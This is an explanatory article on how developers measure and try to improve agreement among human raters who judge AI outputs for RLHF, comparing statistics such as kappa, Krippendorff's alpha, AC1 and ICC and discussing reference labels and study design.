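# Measuring whether training, rubric changes and coordinators improve agreement among human raters of AI outputs

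## How human feedback is labelled and what agreement means

Human feedback consists of people's judgements of an AI system's outputs. For example, a person reads a question and two answers from a chatbot, then picks the better answer. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, train the next version of the system on them, and use further choices to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. Two people who compare the same answers often choose differently, so developers try to make raters judge more alike by training them, rewriting their instructions, or appointing someone to answer their questions. Whether such a measure worked has to be tested, and a rise in agreement is not enough to show that it did.

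A rater (many papers write "labeller" or "annotator") is a person who compares or scores AI outputs. An item is one thing a rater judges, such as a prompt with two responses. The rubric is the written instructions and scale that raters use. Agreement is how often raters' judgements of the same item match, or how close those judgements are.

### How judgements become training data and test results

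Raters choose between outputs, score a single output on a scale, or work through a checklist. Lambert's online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the choice between relative and absolute judgements as the biggest decision in collecting preference data, and describes training on relative judgements as common practice. Raters comparing two outputs are seldom limited to picking A or B. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. In OpenAI's project on summarizing Reddit posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters used a nine-point scale to mark how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Developers often reduce these graded comparisons to a binary signal before training.

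*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used all of these forms. Raters ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, gave outputs an overall score from 1 to 7, and answered eleven yes/no questions, such as whether an output gave harmful advice. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise choices, so nine outputs yield 36. These choices are far from independent because they come from one person on one prompt. When the researchers shuffled such choices into the data as if they were separate, the model they were training overfitted after a single pass.

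A reward model is a program that learns to predict raters' choices. It assigns a number r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x, and predicts that a rater will prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all recorded choices, where y_w is the response the rater picked and y_l is the other one. If raters split 70 to 30 on pairs of some kind, the best-fitting gap in reward is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. If they split evenly, the gap is zero. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high reward, so disagreement among raters weakens the training signal favouring either kind of response. A given split has the same effect whether it comes from carelessness or from different views.

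Researchers also use the same kinds of judgement to test finished systems. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to rank unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

### Where developers change or filter the people

Stiennon and colleagues hired raters through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling firms, and paid them for a training round on a shared set of items. For some items, raters immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on. During the main work, 10 to 20% of each rater's items came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compute agreement and show raters where they differed. Raters could ask questions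 in a chat room, come to office hours, or discuss disagreements by video call. The researchers fired the lowest performers.

The InstructGPT project added a screening test for raters before labelling began and kept revising the rubric. Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but decided that this required too much speculation about how the output would be used, and replaced the question with narrower ones.

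Many developers now buy human feedback data from specialist firms. Lambert describes a typical contract of six weeks with weekly deliveries, in which the first weeks go to "calibration" and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. He calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. A coordinator may work between the buyer's researchers and the raters, answering questions, relaying rulings, reviewing work or settling disputes. Little public information exists about this role. Patwardhan and colleagues promoted their best task writers to reviewers and their best reviewers to lead reviewers, who mentored others, but they used this system for writing tasks, not for grading outputs.

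Some of these stages change how people judge, while others change only which raters remain. If two raters in a group of ten agree with nobody, removing them raises the group's average agreement even though the other eight have not changed their judgements. Higher agreement also does not guarantee better training data. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out raters with poorer agreement did not help their reward model, and that including low-confidence labels was better than dropping them.

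### Agreement, accuracy and two senses of calibration

Raters can agree with each other without anyone knowing the right answer. Accuracy is how often a rater matches the reference label, which is the judgement counted as correct for an item and set independently of the raters being tested. Agreement with researchers falls between the two. Stiennon and colleagues treated it as accuracy, which was reasonable for their purpose because they had defined a good summary as one they judged to be good. It would be a poor substitute for accuracy on a question about a drug dosage, unless the researchers had expertise in pharmacy.

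Agreement can also rise while accuracy falls. For example, a training session that teaches all raters to prefer the longer answer increases agreement but makes them less accurate on items where the shorter answer is right. Raw percentage agreement also needs a baseline, because two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree about half the time. Chance-corrected statistics such as kappa and alpha measure agreement beyond what a stated model of guessing would produce.

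"Calibration" has two meanings in this literature, sometimes within one paper. Confidence calibration is the match between a rater's stated confidence and how often the rater is right. Stiennon and colleagues used this sense when they computed, for each rater, the confidence level above which they expected that rater's labels to agree with the researchers 80% of the time on average. The other sense is raters applying the rubric in the same way. A calibration session is a meeting or exercise in which raters compare judgements for this purpose, and Stiennon and colleagues used their shared pool of items for this second kind of calibration. Raters who apply a rubric identically may all be overconfident, so success in one sense is little evidence of success in the other.

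### Agreement rates, early and recent

People still quote the early agreement figures as benchmarks, though they are now dated. On summaries from one baseline model, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points) and that researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). These ranges overlap, so the figures don't show that raters did better than researchers. Across the training data, raters agreed with one another 72% of the time. Agreement depended heavily on the difficulty of the items and the skill of the raters. It ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest, and it reached about 95% among researchers who had discussed the items. Taking the most common answer of three raters, with their individual judgments unchanged, raised agreement with researchers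 from 72% to 77%.

Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% (±1.5) among the raters who produced their training data and 77.3% (±1.3) among a second, "held-out" group who produced none. Only the first group had gone through screening. The researchers had selected its members on four counts:

- agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive
- agreement with the researchers' rankings of outputs
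- the quality of their written replies to delicate prompts
- their own account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech

The cutoffs were soft: 75% for the two agreement measures and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The held-out raters came from the same vendors but did not take this test.

The unscreened group agreed more, but this does not show that screening lowers agreement or is useless, because the researchers hired the two groups separately for different jobs instead of randomly dividing one pool of candidates. The instructions also differed. Raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Unless both groups rated the same items under the same instructions, the 4.7-point gap could easily come from a different mix of easy and hard comparisons, given the twenty-point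 spread in the earlier project. The screening test also selected raters for agreeing with the researchers and recognising sensitive content, which is not quite the same as agreeing with fellow raters. A fair test of screening would admit some candidates by the test and others at random from the same pool, then give everyone the same work.

Rates from 2025 and 2026 vary far more, and much of the variation seems to depend on the kind of question raters are asked. Patwardhan and colleagues found 70.8% agreement among professionals who compared whole pieces of work. That is close to the older rates, but the similarity means less than it seems to because the calculations differ. Their formula gives half credit when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a side, whereas the summarisation project left out indifferent answers. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on professional tasks,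 human raters gave pass/fail verdicts on single criteria and agreed 99.8% of the time, against 57.6% expected by chance. This doesn't show that people agree about the quality of professional work, because whoever writes such criteria has already decided what counts, and raters only have to judge whether each one is met.

Agreement is lower on judgements about emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated AI replies to people seeking support. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.80 on how far a reply soothes, 0.69 on how far it reframes, and 0.40 on how far it endorses (interval 0.04 to 0.64). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figures. Three psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute calibration session with practice ratings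 and group discussion. The intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect reliability and anything under 0.40 is conventionally poor, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. No psychiatrists rated the responses without the session, so the study cannot show how the session affected agreement.

### When agreement is a goal at all

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes of annotation that developers often leave unstated. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a single standard set out in the rubric. In descriptive annotation, raters record their own views, and the differences between those views are part of the result.

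The prescriptive approach is most justified when a system must behave consistently. A social media company that moderates posts under a published policy needs labels that follow the policy, whatever the raters think of it. Disagreement then indicates that somebody misapplied the rubric or that the rubric has a gap. Outsiders can also read the standard and dispute it. The descriptive approach is most justified when no single standard should override the others. A majority vote on what is hateful discards the minority's answer, and the minority may be the people the posts target. A developer who keeps the full spread of answers can estimate how acceptable an output would be to different users. However, mistakes and sincere disagreement look alike in the data, and getting a representative spread may take dozens or hundreds of raters per item.

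In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks why a developer should heed raters at all, and describes three possible answers. In the extension model, raters stand in for designers, who lack the time to judge every case and may overrule any label they dislike. This keeps responsibility for the system's conduct with the company that built it, and the company arguably has the right to decide matters such as tone. In the evidence model, raters know something the designers do not, such as whether a dosage is correct or what a community finds offensive. Ignoring competent raters would then be irrational, and adding more of them usually strengthens the evidence. In the authority model, a random or representative group of raters settles a question because of whom they represent. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy, where the argument for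 giving raters authority is that a handful of designers would otherwise decide for everybody.

Agreement between raters is a sensible check under extension and when raters provide evidence about facts. Coyne considers it out of place under authority and when raters provide evidence about a community's views, because calibrating them with worked examples would suppress the independence that gives their answers any weight. He classes the InstructGPT project as mainly extension. He classes Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant as evidence, since Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers interpret those two words for themselves. He advises splitting the rater's task into separate qualities and choosing extension, evidence or authority for each.

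The psychiatrists' ratings show how much this choice can matter. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Another gave a 4 to 170 responses, 163 of which the first had given a 2. In interviews, the strict rater wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was content if the response did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that an average of the two matches nobody's clinical judgement and that developers should preserve the disagreement. Under a prescriptive approach, the developer could instead add a line to the rubric saying whether the reminder is compulsory. That would probably settle the question and raise agreement sharply, but the rise would come from the developer picking a side. Whether that counts as an improvement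 depends on whether the question was the developer's to decide.

### The causal question

Suppose a developer adds a line to the rubric in March, and agreement rises from 70% to 76% by May. The effect of the change is the difference between that 76% and the agreement the same raters would have reached on the same items, at the same time, without the new line. This second figure is the counterfactual, and nobody observed it. Agreement might have risen anyway because the raters improved with practice, the weakest raters left, or the newer items were easier.

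Stiennon and colleagues credited their procedure for the high agreement between raters and researchers. In an earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, raters and researchers had disagreed about quality. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected judgements in large batches and kept in close contact with the raters through instructions, chat and regular feedback. They also used larger models. Their explanation is plausible, but the two projects differ in too many ways to show how raters would have done with large batches and no close contact.

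The same people cannot work with and without a change at the same time, so a study has to compare them with other people. To compare rubrics, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups, which labelled the same 200 posts under different instructions. Because the assignment was random, each group's labels estimate how the other two groups would have labelled the posts under its instructions.

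## Choosing an agreement statistic

To compare groups of raters like these, a researcher needs one number for each group's agreement. Many formulas exist, and they can rank the same two groups in opposite orders. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a test by ten Hove and colleagues in which 20 indices gave significantly different results on the same data. The formulas differ mainly in how they adjust for chance agreement and whether they count close ratings as partial agreement.

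### Two raters and unordered labels

Percent agreement, P_o, is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, researchers often average P_o over all pairs, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines raw agreement as the share of items on which every rater agrees. If three raters are unanimous on 70% of pass/fail items, their raw agreement is 70% but their average pairwise agreement is 80%, because one of the three pairs matches on each remaining item.

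Guessing produces more matches when there are fewer labels to choose from, or when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and Gwet's AC1 all correct for this with the same expression:

(P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e is the agreement that guessing would produce. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when raters match no more often than the guessing model predicts. The three coefficients differ only in P_e:

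- Cohen's kappa (κ): P_e = Σ p₁c p₂c, where p₁c and p₂c are the shares of items to which raters 1 and 2 give label c. The model is two people who hand out labels at random, each in their own usual proportions.
- Scott's pi (π): P_e = Σ p̄c², where p̄c is the average of the two raters' shares.
- Gwet's AC1: P_e = Σ p̄c(1 − p̄c) / (K − 1), where K is the number of labels. For two labels this is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of positive labels. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, this value can never exceed 0.5.

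### More raters, missing ratings and ordered scales

Fleiss' kappa can measure agreement among more than two raters. If n raters judge item i and n_ij of them choose label j, then the share of rater pairs that match on the item is P_i = Σ n_ij(n_ij − 1) / (n(n − 1)). The average of P_i over all items replaces P_o, and P_e is Σ p_j², where p_j is label j's share of all ratings. Despite its name, this coefficient extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*). Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every item.

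Krippendorff's alpha has no such requirement, which suits projects where each rater sees a different subset of items. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, observed disagreement over the disagreement that chance would produce. *Metric Hub* (2026) gives the full formula:

α = 1 − (n − 1) Σ o_xy δ(x, y) / Σ n_x n_y δ(x, y)

The researcher first drops items with a single rating. To get o_xy, they list every ordered pair of ratings that different raters gave the same item, weight each pair by 1/(m − 1), where m is the item's number of ratings, and add up the weights of the pairs with values x and y. The number of remaining ratings with value x is n_x, and n is the total. The distance δ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch when labels are unordered, and can be (x − y)² when they are scores. For two raters, alpha approaches Scott's pi as the number of items grows. With 100 items and a pi of 0.44, alpha and pi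 differ by about 0.003. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) incorrectly equates two-rater alpha with Cohen's kappa.

Weighted kappa counts near misses on an ordered scale as partial agreement between two raters. It is 1 − Σ w_xy q_xy / Σ w_xy p₁x p₂y, where q_xy is the share of items that get x from one rater and y from the other. The weight w_xy is usually the distance |x − y| or its square.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. It divides the variation between items by the total variation:

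ICC = σ²_items / (σ²_items + σ²_raters + σ²_error)

This is the absolute-agreement form. The consistency form leaves out σ²_raters, the variation due to some raters scoring higher than others overall. Either form can describe one rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores. Averages are more reliable, so a single-rater ICC of 0.50 corresponds to 0.75 for the mean of three raters. If a researcher reported the single-rater ICC before a training session and the three-rater ICC afterwards, there would appear to be a large improvement even if agreement had not changed.

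| Statistic | Raters | Copes with missing ratings | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Only by skipping incomplete pairs | Unordered |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Unordered |
| Weighted kappa | Two | No | Ordered |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more | No | Unordered |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Unordered, ordered or numerical |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Yes | Unordered (AC2, a weighted version, for ordered) |
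| ICC | Two or more | Yes, with a suitable model | Numerical |

### How the mix of labels moves kappa

Suppose two raters mark 100 responses as pass or fail, and each passes half. They agree on 90 responses, of which both pass 45 and both fail 45. P_e is 0.50 for both kappa and AC1, so both coefficients are (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80.

Suppose that the AI system has improved, and each rater passes 90 responses in the next batch. They still match on 90, passing 85 and failing 5. For kappa, P_e is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. For AC1, P_e is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is 0.72/0.82 = 0.88. Kappa has nearly halved and AC1 has risen, even though the raters match as often as before.

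Kappa can therefore differ between two arms (groups of raters assigned to different versions of a process) simply because the proportions of their labels differ. This may happen because one arm had easier items. Giving every arm the same items removes that cause, but a new rubric can still change the proportions by making raters more lenient.

Even the way a researcher records the judgements can change kappa. Suppose two raters compare responses from a new and an old model, shown in random order, and pick the same response 90% of the time. If the researcher records the picks as "left" or "right", the picks split about evenly and kappa is about 0.80. If the researcher records the same picks as "new" or "old", and 90% of them favour the new model, kappa is 0.44.

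The ICC has a similar weakness. A batch of uniformly good responses will have a lower ICC than a mixed batch, even if raters differ by the same number of points. For example, if rater and error variance add up to 0.5, the ICC is 0.80 when the variance between items is 2.0 and 0.50 when it is 0.5.

### Which correction is right

Critics call it a paradox that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high. Kappa's defenders can point out that in the second batch, 15 responses got a fail from at least one rater, and the raters agreed on only 5 of those. That should worry a developer who wants to use the labels to find bad responses, so the kappa of 0.44 is a fair warning. Krippendorff defends alpha on similar grounds. According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), alpha is 0 when observers cannot distinguish among the items, or assign values at random from the overall distribution.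 *Do not force agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff, criticizes him for redefining reliability and maintains that these coefficients indicate agreement between raters.

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, argue that kappa and other standard corrections for chance agreement are unrealistic because they assume raters guess deliberately and as much as possible, whereas real raters guess reluctantly, when an item is hard. To test this, they had over 300 people judge online which of several bars was longest. From 9,950 pairs of judgements they assembled 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each, varying the number of labels, the difficulty, and the mix of labels. They knew the right answers and had arranged the bars so that guesses would fall between the two longest, so they could estimate chance agreement as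 twice the share of items on which both raters made the same mistake. They subtracted this from the observed agreement to get "true" reliability.

Raw agreement tracked true reliability best, with a squared correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for AC1 and 0.31 for kappa and alpha. When the mix of labels went from 50/50 to 99/1, true reliability stayed at about 0.55, while kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04. Raw agreement averaged 0.69, which was too high, and AC1 came closest to true reliability, with an average of 0.60.

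This is good evidence that kappa can misrepresent honest raters on a perceptual task, but it applies less well to ratings of AI outputs. People judging bars have no reason to favour one answer when in doubt, whereas a rater who has passed 90 of the last 100 responses may well pass a doubtful one out of habit. Chance agreement would then increase with the imbalance between passes and fails, as kappa's model predicts.

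AC1 can also be misleadingly high. If two raters each pass a random 90% of responses without reading them, they will agree on about 82%. Their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is (0.82 − 0.18)/0.82 = 0.78.

*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* compares many coefficients over hundreds of thousands of tables and favors a simpler one, the G index, although it also finds that AC1 gives fair estimates when labels are uneven. For two labels, G is 2P_o − 1, which is 0.80 in both batches above. Because this only rescales raw agreement, it adds no information to a comparison of arms.

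No formula can settle the dispute because the two sides want to measure different things. Kappa and alpha are better for checking whether labels distinguish between items, while raw agreement and AC1 come closer to measuring how often a second rater would have given the same verdict.

### A recalibration with two verdicts

The choice of statistic changes the result of a real attempt to improve agreement. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) and a colleague labelled 120 conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer requests. On one question, whether the agent had complied with company policy, their labels matched in 65.0% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.317 and an AC1 of 0.315. They then met once, decided to judge compliance by the final state and to forgive missteps that the agent had corrected, and independently relabelled all 120 conversations.

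Raw agreement rose to 74.2%, or 11 more conversations. Kappa slipped to 0.306. AC1 nearly doubled, to 0.595.

Both annotators had begun to answer "compliant" more often. Their average rate in the second round, calculated from the published figures, was about 76%. This raised kappa's chance term from 0.49 to 0.63, so kappa showed no gain, while AC1's chance term fell from 0.49 to 0.36, so AC1 showed a larger gain than raw agreement did. Im had specified both coefficients before the study, which is better than choosing one afterwards, but a reader could still conclude either that the meeting did nothing or that it worked very well. In the second round, the annotators also answered a more forgiving question, about conversations they had already read. The figures show at most that the annotators agreed more often under the new criterion. The annotators may be no better at telling a compliant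 conversation from a non-compliant one.

### Severity

Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower or higher than others across all items. Suppose one rater's scores are spread evenly over 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a second rater always gives one point less. The correlation between them is exactly 1, and their exact agreement is 0. Klie and colleagues warn against using correlation as a measure of agreement for this reason. The other statistics fall in between:

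- Unweighted kappa is −0.23.
- Weighted kappa is 0.33 with linear weights and 0.71 with squared ones.
- Alpha with squared distances is about 0.67.
- The ICC is 1 in its consistency form and about 0.71 in its absolute-agreement form.

A calibration session that taught the second rater to add a point would raise exact agreement from 0 to 100% but leave the consistency ICC unchanged. The session would help if the developer compared scores from different raters or applied a pass mark. It would make no difference if the same rater always scored both responses to a prompt and the developer recorded only which one scored higher, because the rater's constant severity would cancel out.

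Differences in severity between raters also affect pass/fail labels, and Cohen's kappa partly hides them. If one rater passes 90% of items and the other 50%, and they agree on 60%, Cohen's kappa is 0.20 but Scott's pi is only 0.05. Kappa is higher because its estimate of chance agreement is lower than pi's when raters' pass rates differ. Pi or alpha is therefore the safer choice for testing whether training has brought raters to a common standard.

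### Raters' agreement with themselves

Raters also disagree with their own earlier judgements. *Consistency is Key* (2023), a study of text annotation, had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items from each of four tasks, then label the same items again two weeks later. They repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched one another 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so both rates would probably be higher on ordinary items.

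If raters' judgements on different occasions are independent, two raters cannot match each other more often than they match themselves on average. Suppose rater A would pass a certain response with probability a on any given day, and rater B with probability b. A's self-consistency, the chance of giving the same answer twice, is a² + (1 − a)², and B's is b² + (1 − b)². The chance that A and B match is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which equals their average self-consistency minus (a − b)².

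By this reasoning, about 26 of the 33 percentage points of disagreement among the crowdworkers would remain even if everyone held the same views. A meeting that aligned their views but left each person's ratings as inconsistent as before could raise agreement only to about 74%. To raise it further, each person would have to rate more consistently, perhaps with the help of a clearer rubric. The calculation assumes that raters have forgotten their first answers, since remembering them raises self-consistency, and that they have not changed their minds in the meantime, since that lowers it. Two earlier studies reviewed in *Consistency is Key* found that self-consistency declines as the interval between ratings grows, so the arms of a study need the same interval.

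Even experts can be inconsistent with themselves. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, then repeated the task twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the expert's readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had designed the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it was not the cause. This is an extreme case, with a single reader, an interpretive task and labels that had names but no definitions.

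*Consistency is Key* proposed using raters' self-consistency to diagnose why they disagree, but its own experiment did not confirm the scheme. Under the proposal, raters who disagree but repeat their own answers hold different views, while those who disagree and change their own answers are facing ambiguous items or not paying attention. Two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their classifications did not explain the agreement rates.

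### Why verbal bands cannot judge a change

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. Under the best-known scheme, by Landis and Koch (1977), 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, and other schemes put them elsewhere. Klie and colleagues list one scheme in which 0.77 is "substantial" and another in which it is "excellent", while Krippendorff would allow only tentative conclusions from an alpha of 0.77. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still uses fixed cutoffs, calling values above 0.6 generally acceptable and values above 0.8 strong.

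Bands are especially poor for judging changes in agreement. A rise from 0.60 to 0.61 moves a project from "moderate" to "substantial", but a rise from 0.61 to 0.80 doesn't change its band. The two batches of responses above fall into different bands although the raters matched equally often. The same bands also can't be used for every coefficient. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to apply the Landis and Koch bands to AC1. On tau2-bench, doing so would rate the annotators' agreement "moderate" by AC1, although it was "fair" by kappa. The size of the difference between arms, with a confidence interval, is far more informative than a band for each arm.

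### Settling the choice in advance

A researcher should name one primary statistic before collecting any ratings, because it is easy afterwards to prefer whichever one changed. Krippendorff's alpha is a good default for categories because it handles many raters and missing ratings. AC1 is defensible if most items will get the same label and the aim is for raters to give the same verdict, but not if the labels have to identify rare failures. For scores, the absolute-agreement ICC is the better default. The consistency form is enough only if differences in rater severity don't affect how the developer uses the scores. The researcher should also decide in advance on the weights or distances, the treatment of ties, how picks are recorded, and the number of raters per item. Klie and colleagues note that agreement tends to fall as the number of raters per item rises.

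Researchers should report raw pairwise agreement and the share of each label beside the primary statistic, for every arm and period. If kappa or alpha changes while raw agreement doesn't, the likely reason is a change in the label mix. If raw agreement rises while the label shares hold steady, a shift in labels doesn't explain the rise, though raters may not be agreeing on the right answer. If raw agreement rises while labels become concentrated in one category, as on tau2-bench, researchers should also calculate agreement on the rarer label. This is twice the number of items to which both raters gave that label, divided by the total number of times either rater used it. In the second batch of responses above, agreement is 10/20, or 50%, for fails and 170/180, or 94%, for passes.

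## Measuring accuracy and calibration as well as agreement

All of these statistics compare raters with one another, so none can reveal a mistake that every rater makes. Suppose two raters judge pass/fail items that each have one right answer. Each rater is right on 80% of items, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. A trainer then teaches them one rule, such as failing any response that cites no source, and the rule gives the right answer on 80% of items. If both always follow it, they agree on 100% of items and are still right on 80%.

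The labels may even have become less useful. Developers often take the majority verdict of three raters. If each rater is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of items. If they all follow the same rule and so make the same mistakes, the majority is right on only 80%.

When items have right answers, low agreement limits how accurate raters can be on average. If two raters disagree on a pass/fail item, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they agree on a share A of the items, their average accuracy must lie between (1 − A)/2 and (1 + A)/2. Raters who agree on 68% of items, for example, cannot average more than 84% accuracy. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because even at 100% agreement the average can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

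Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish reliability (whether a measurement can be repeated) from validity (whether it is correct). One interviewee's team was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and chose to label longer passages because this would raise agreement. A stereotype repeated three times in one exchange then counted only once, although the interviewee thought that repetition matters to listeners. Similarly, Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, raised agreement within a panel of AI judges without detectably changing the panel's agreement with human experts.

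Agreement can also stay the same while the labels change. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computing course judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses in two formats, once by scoring each response from 1 to 5 and once by picking the better response. Raters agreed with each other about which response was better to almost the same degree in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.38 and 0.40. But when the same rater judged the same pair in both formats, the two preferences matched only 60% of the time. Some of the mismatches are ordinary inconsistency, since people also change their answers when the format stays the same.

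### Building reference labels

Measuring accuracy requires reference labels, at least for the items used to test raters. These labels are most reliable when they rest on facts a researcher can check by running code, redoing a calculation, or looking up a quotation.

Researchers can also construct items whose answers they know in advance. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) mixed original citations with deliberately corrupted ones and asked three analysts which were on point. It reported how often each analyst matched the expected label separately from how often the analysts matched one another. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and some of the original citations may already have been wrong.

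When no fact settles the question, at least two independent experts should label each item without seeing the raters' answers or discussing their own. Another expert can then adjudicate their differences without knowing who gave which label. If the adjudicator also sees raters' answers, the researcher should hide which arm and period they came from. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes a good example of blinding, in which two annotators labelled 900 AI-generated texts from packets that concealed the model version and experimental condition and presented the answers in a different order to each annotator. This blinding is imperfect because, as the paper notes, an answer's content can suggest its condition. Trained raters might similarly reveal their arm by using the trainer's vocabulary in written explanations, so an adjudicator should see only their labels.

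Blinding also cannot make labels reliable when the question is vague. The same two annotators agreed on 99.4% of answers about capital cities but on only 52.5% of judgements about whether a narrative was responsive (kappa 0.12), so the responsiveness labels would make a poor reference.

The reference set has to resemble the raters' ordinary work. Two of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed warned that an unrepresentative set will systematically miss problems. The reference labels also need checking. For the fact-checking dataset *M4FC* (2025), pairs of crowdworkers checked the labels, and the researchers later verified the whole test set by hand. They found that 0.7% of labels were wrong and that the crowdworkers had often flagged correct ones, so counting every objection as an error would have greatly overstated the error rate.

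Some items have no single right answer, and experts need a way to mark them. Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to five sources:

- error, when an annotator does not follow the instructions
- ambiguity, when the instructions do not settle the answer
- impossibility, when the item does not contain enough information
- subjectivity, when the answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs
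- identity, when the wrong kind of annotator did the work, such as an AI system standing in for people whose preferences the developer wanted

Retraining can correct raters' errors, but it can't supply information that an item lacks. Harvey and colleagues recommend letting annotators say that an item cannot be annotated. The experts who set a reference should have the same option. Researchers should leave the items these experts mark out of the accuracy score and analyse them separately. The experts must mark them before anyone sees the raters' answers, so that a researcher can't drop items because the raters got them wrong. The experts should also use the same rubric and format as the raters, because Dsouza and Kovatchev found that most items with large disagreements in one format did not have large disagreements in the other.

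### When the trainer also sets the reference

Suppose the person who trains the raters also writes the reference labels, and is right on 80% of pass/fail items by an independent standard. Untrained raters who are also right on 80%, and whose errors are independent of the trainer's, match the trainer's labels on 68% of items. If training teaches them to copy the trainer perfectly, their measured accuracy rises from 68% to 100% while their real accuracy stays at 80%. The same thing happens when the author of a new rubric writes the reference labels by applying that rubric.

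Using the raters' own majority vote as the reference creates a similar problem, because each rater helps set the standard used to score them. The three rule-followers above would all appear 100% accurate.

The circularity matters less under Coyne's extension model, in which raters stand in for the designers and matching them is the goal. Even so, the designers should label the test items before training begins and keep those items out of the training, or the raters may simply remember the answers.

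### A benchmark on which raters converged but missed the reference

Raters can agree poorly with a reference through no fault of their own. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 1,000 pairs of Chinese government directives. Experts decided whether the later directive in each pair continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier policy, or was irrelevant to it. Two new annotators then studied a training guide and 90 worked pairs, and labelled 30 further pairs blind. The kappa between the two annotators was 0.519, but their kappas against the reference labels were 0.038 and 0.008. They matched the reference on 5 and 4 of the 30 pairs, respectively.

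Chang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a change in the rubric. The experts who set the reference had been told to call a pair irrelevant only if the subjects were clearly different, whereas the final rubric required both directives to govern the same policy domain. Sixteen of the 30 test pairs fell on this disputed boundary. Similarly, when two earlier coders judged 119 pairs as related or irrelevant, they agreed with each other on 88.2% but with the reference on about 43 to 45%. A later audit of whether one directive's issuer could revise the other's policy changed 60 reference labels to "irrelevant". Three of those pairs were in the blind test, and both new annotators had already labelled all three irrelevant.

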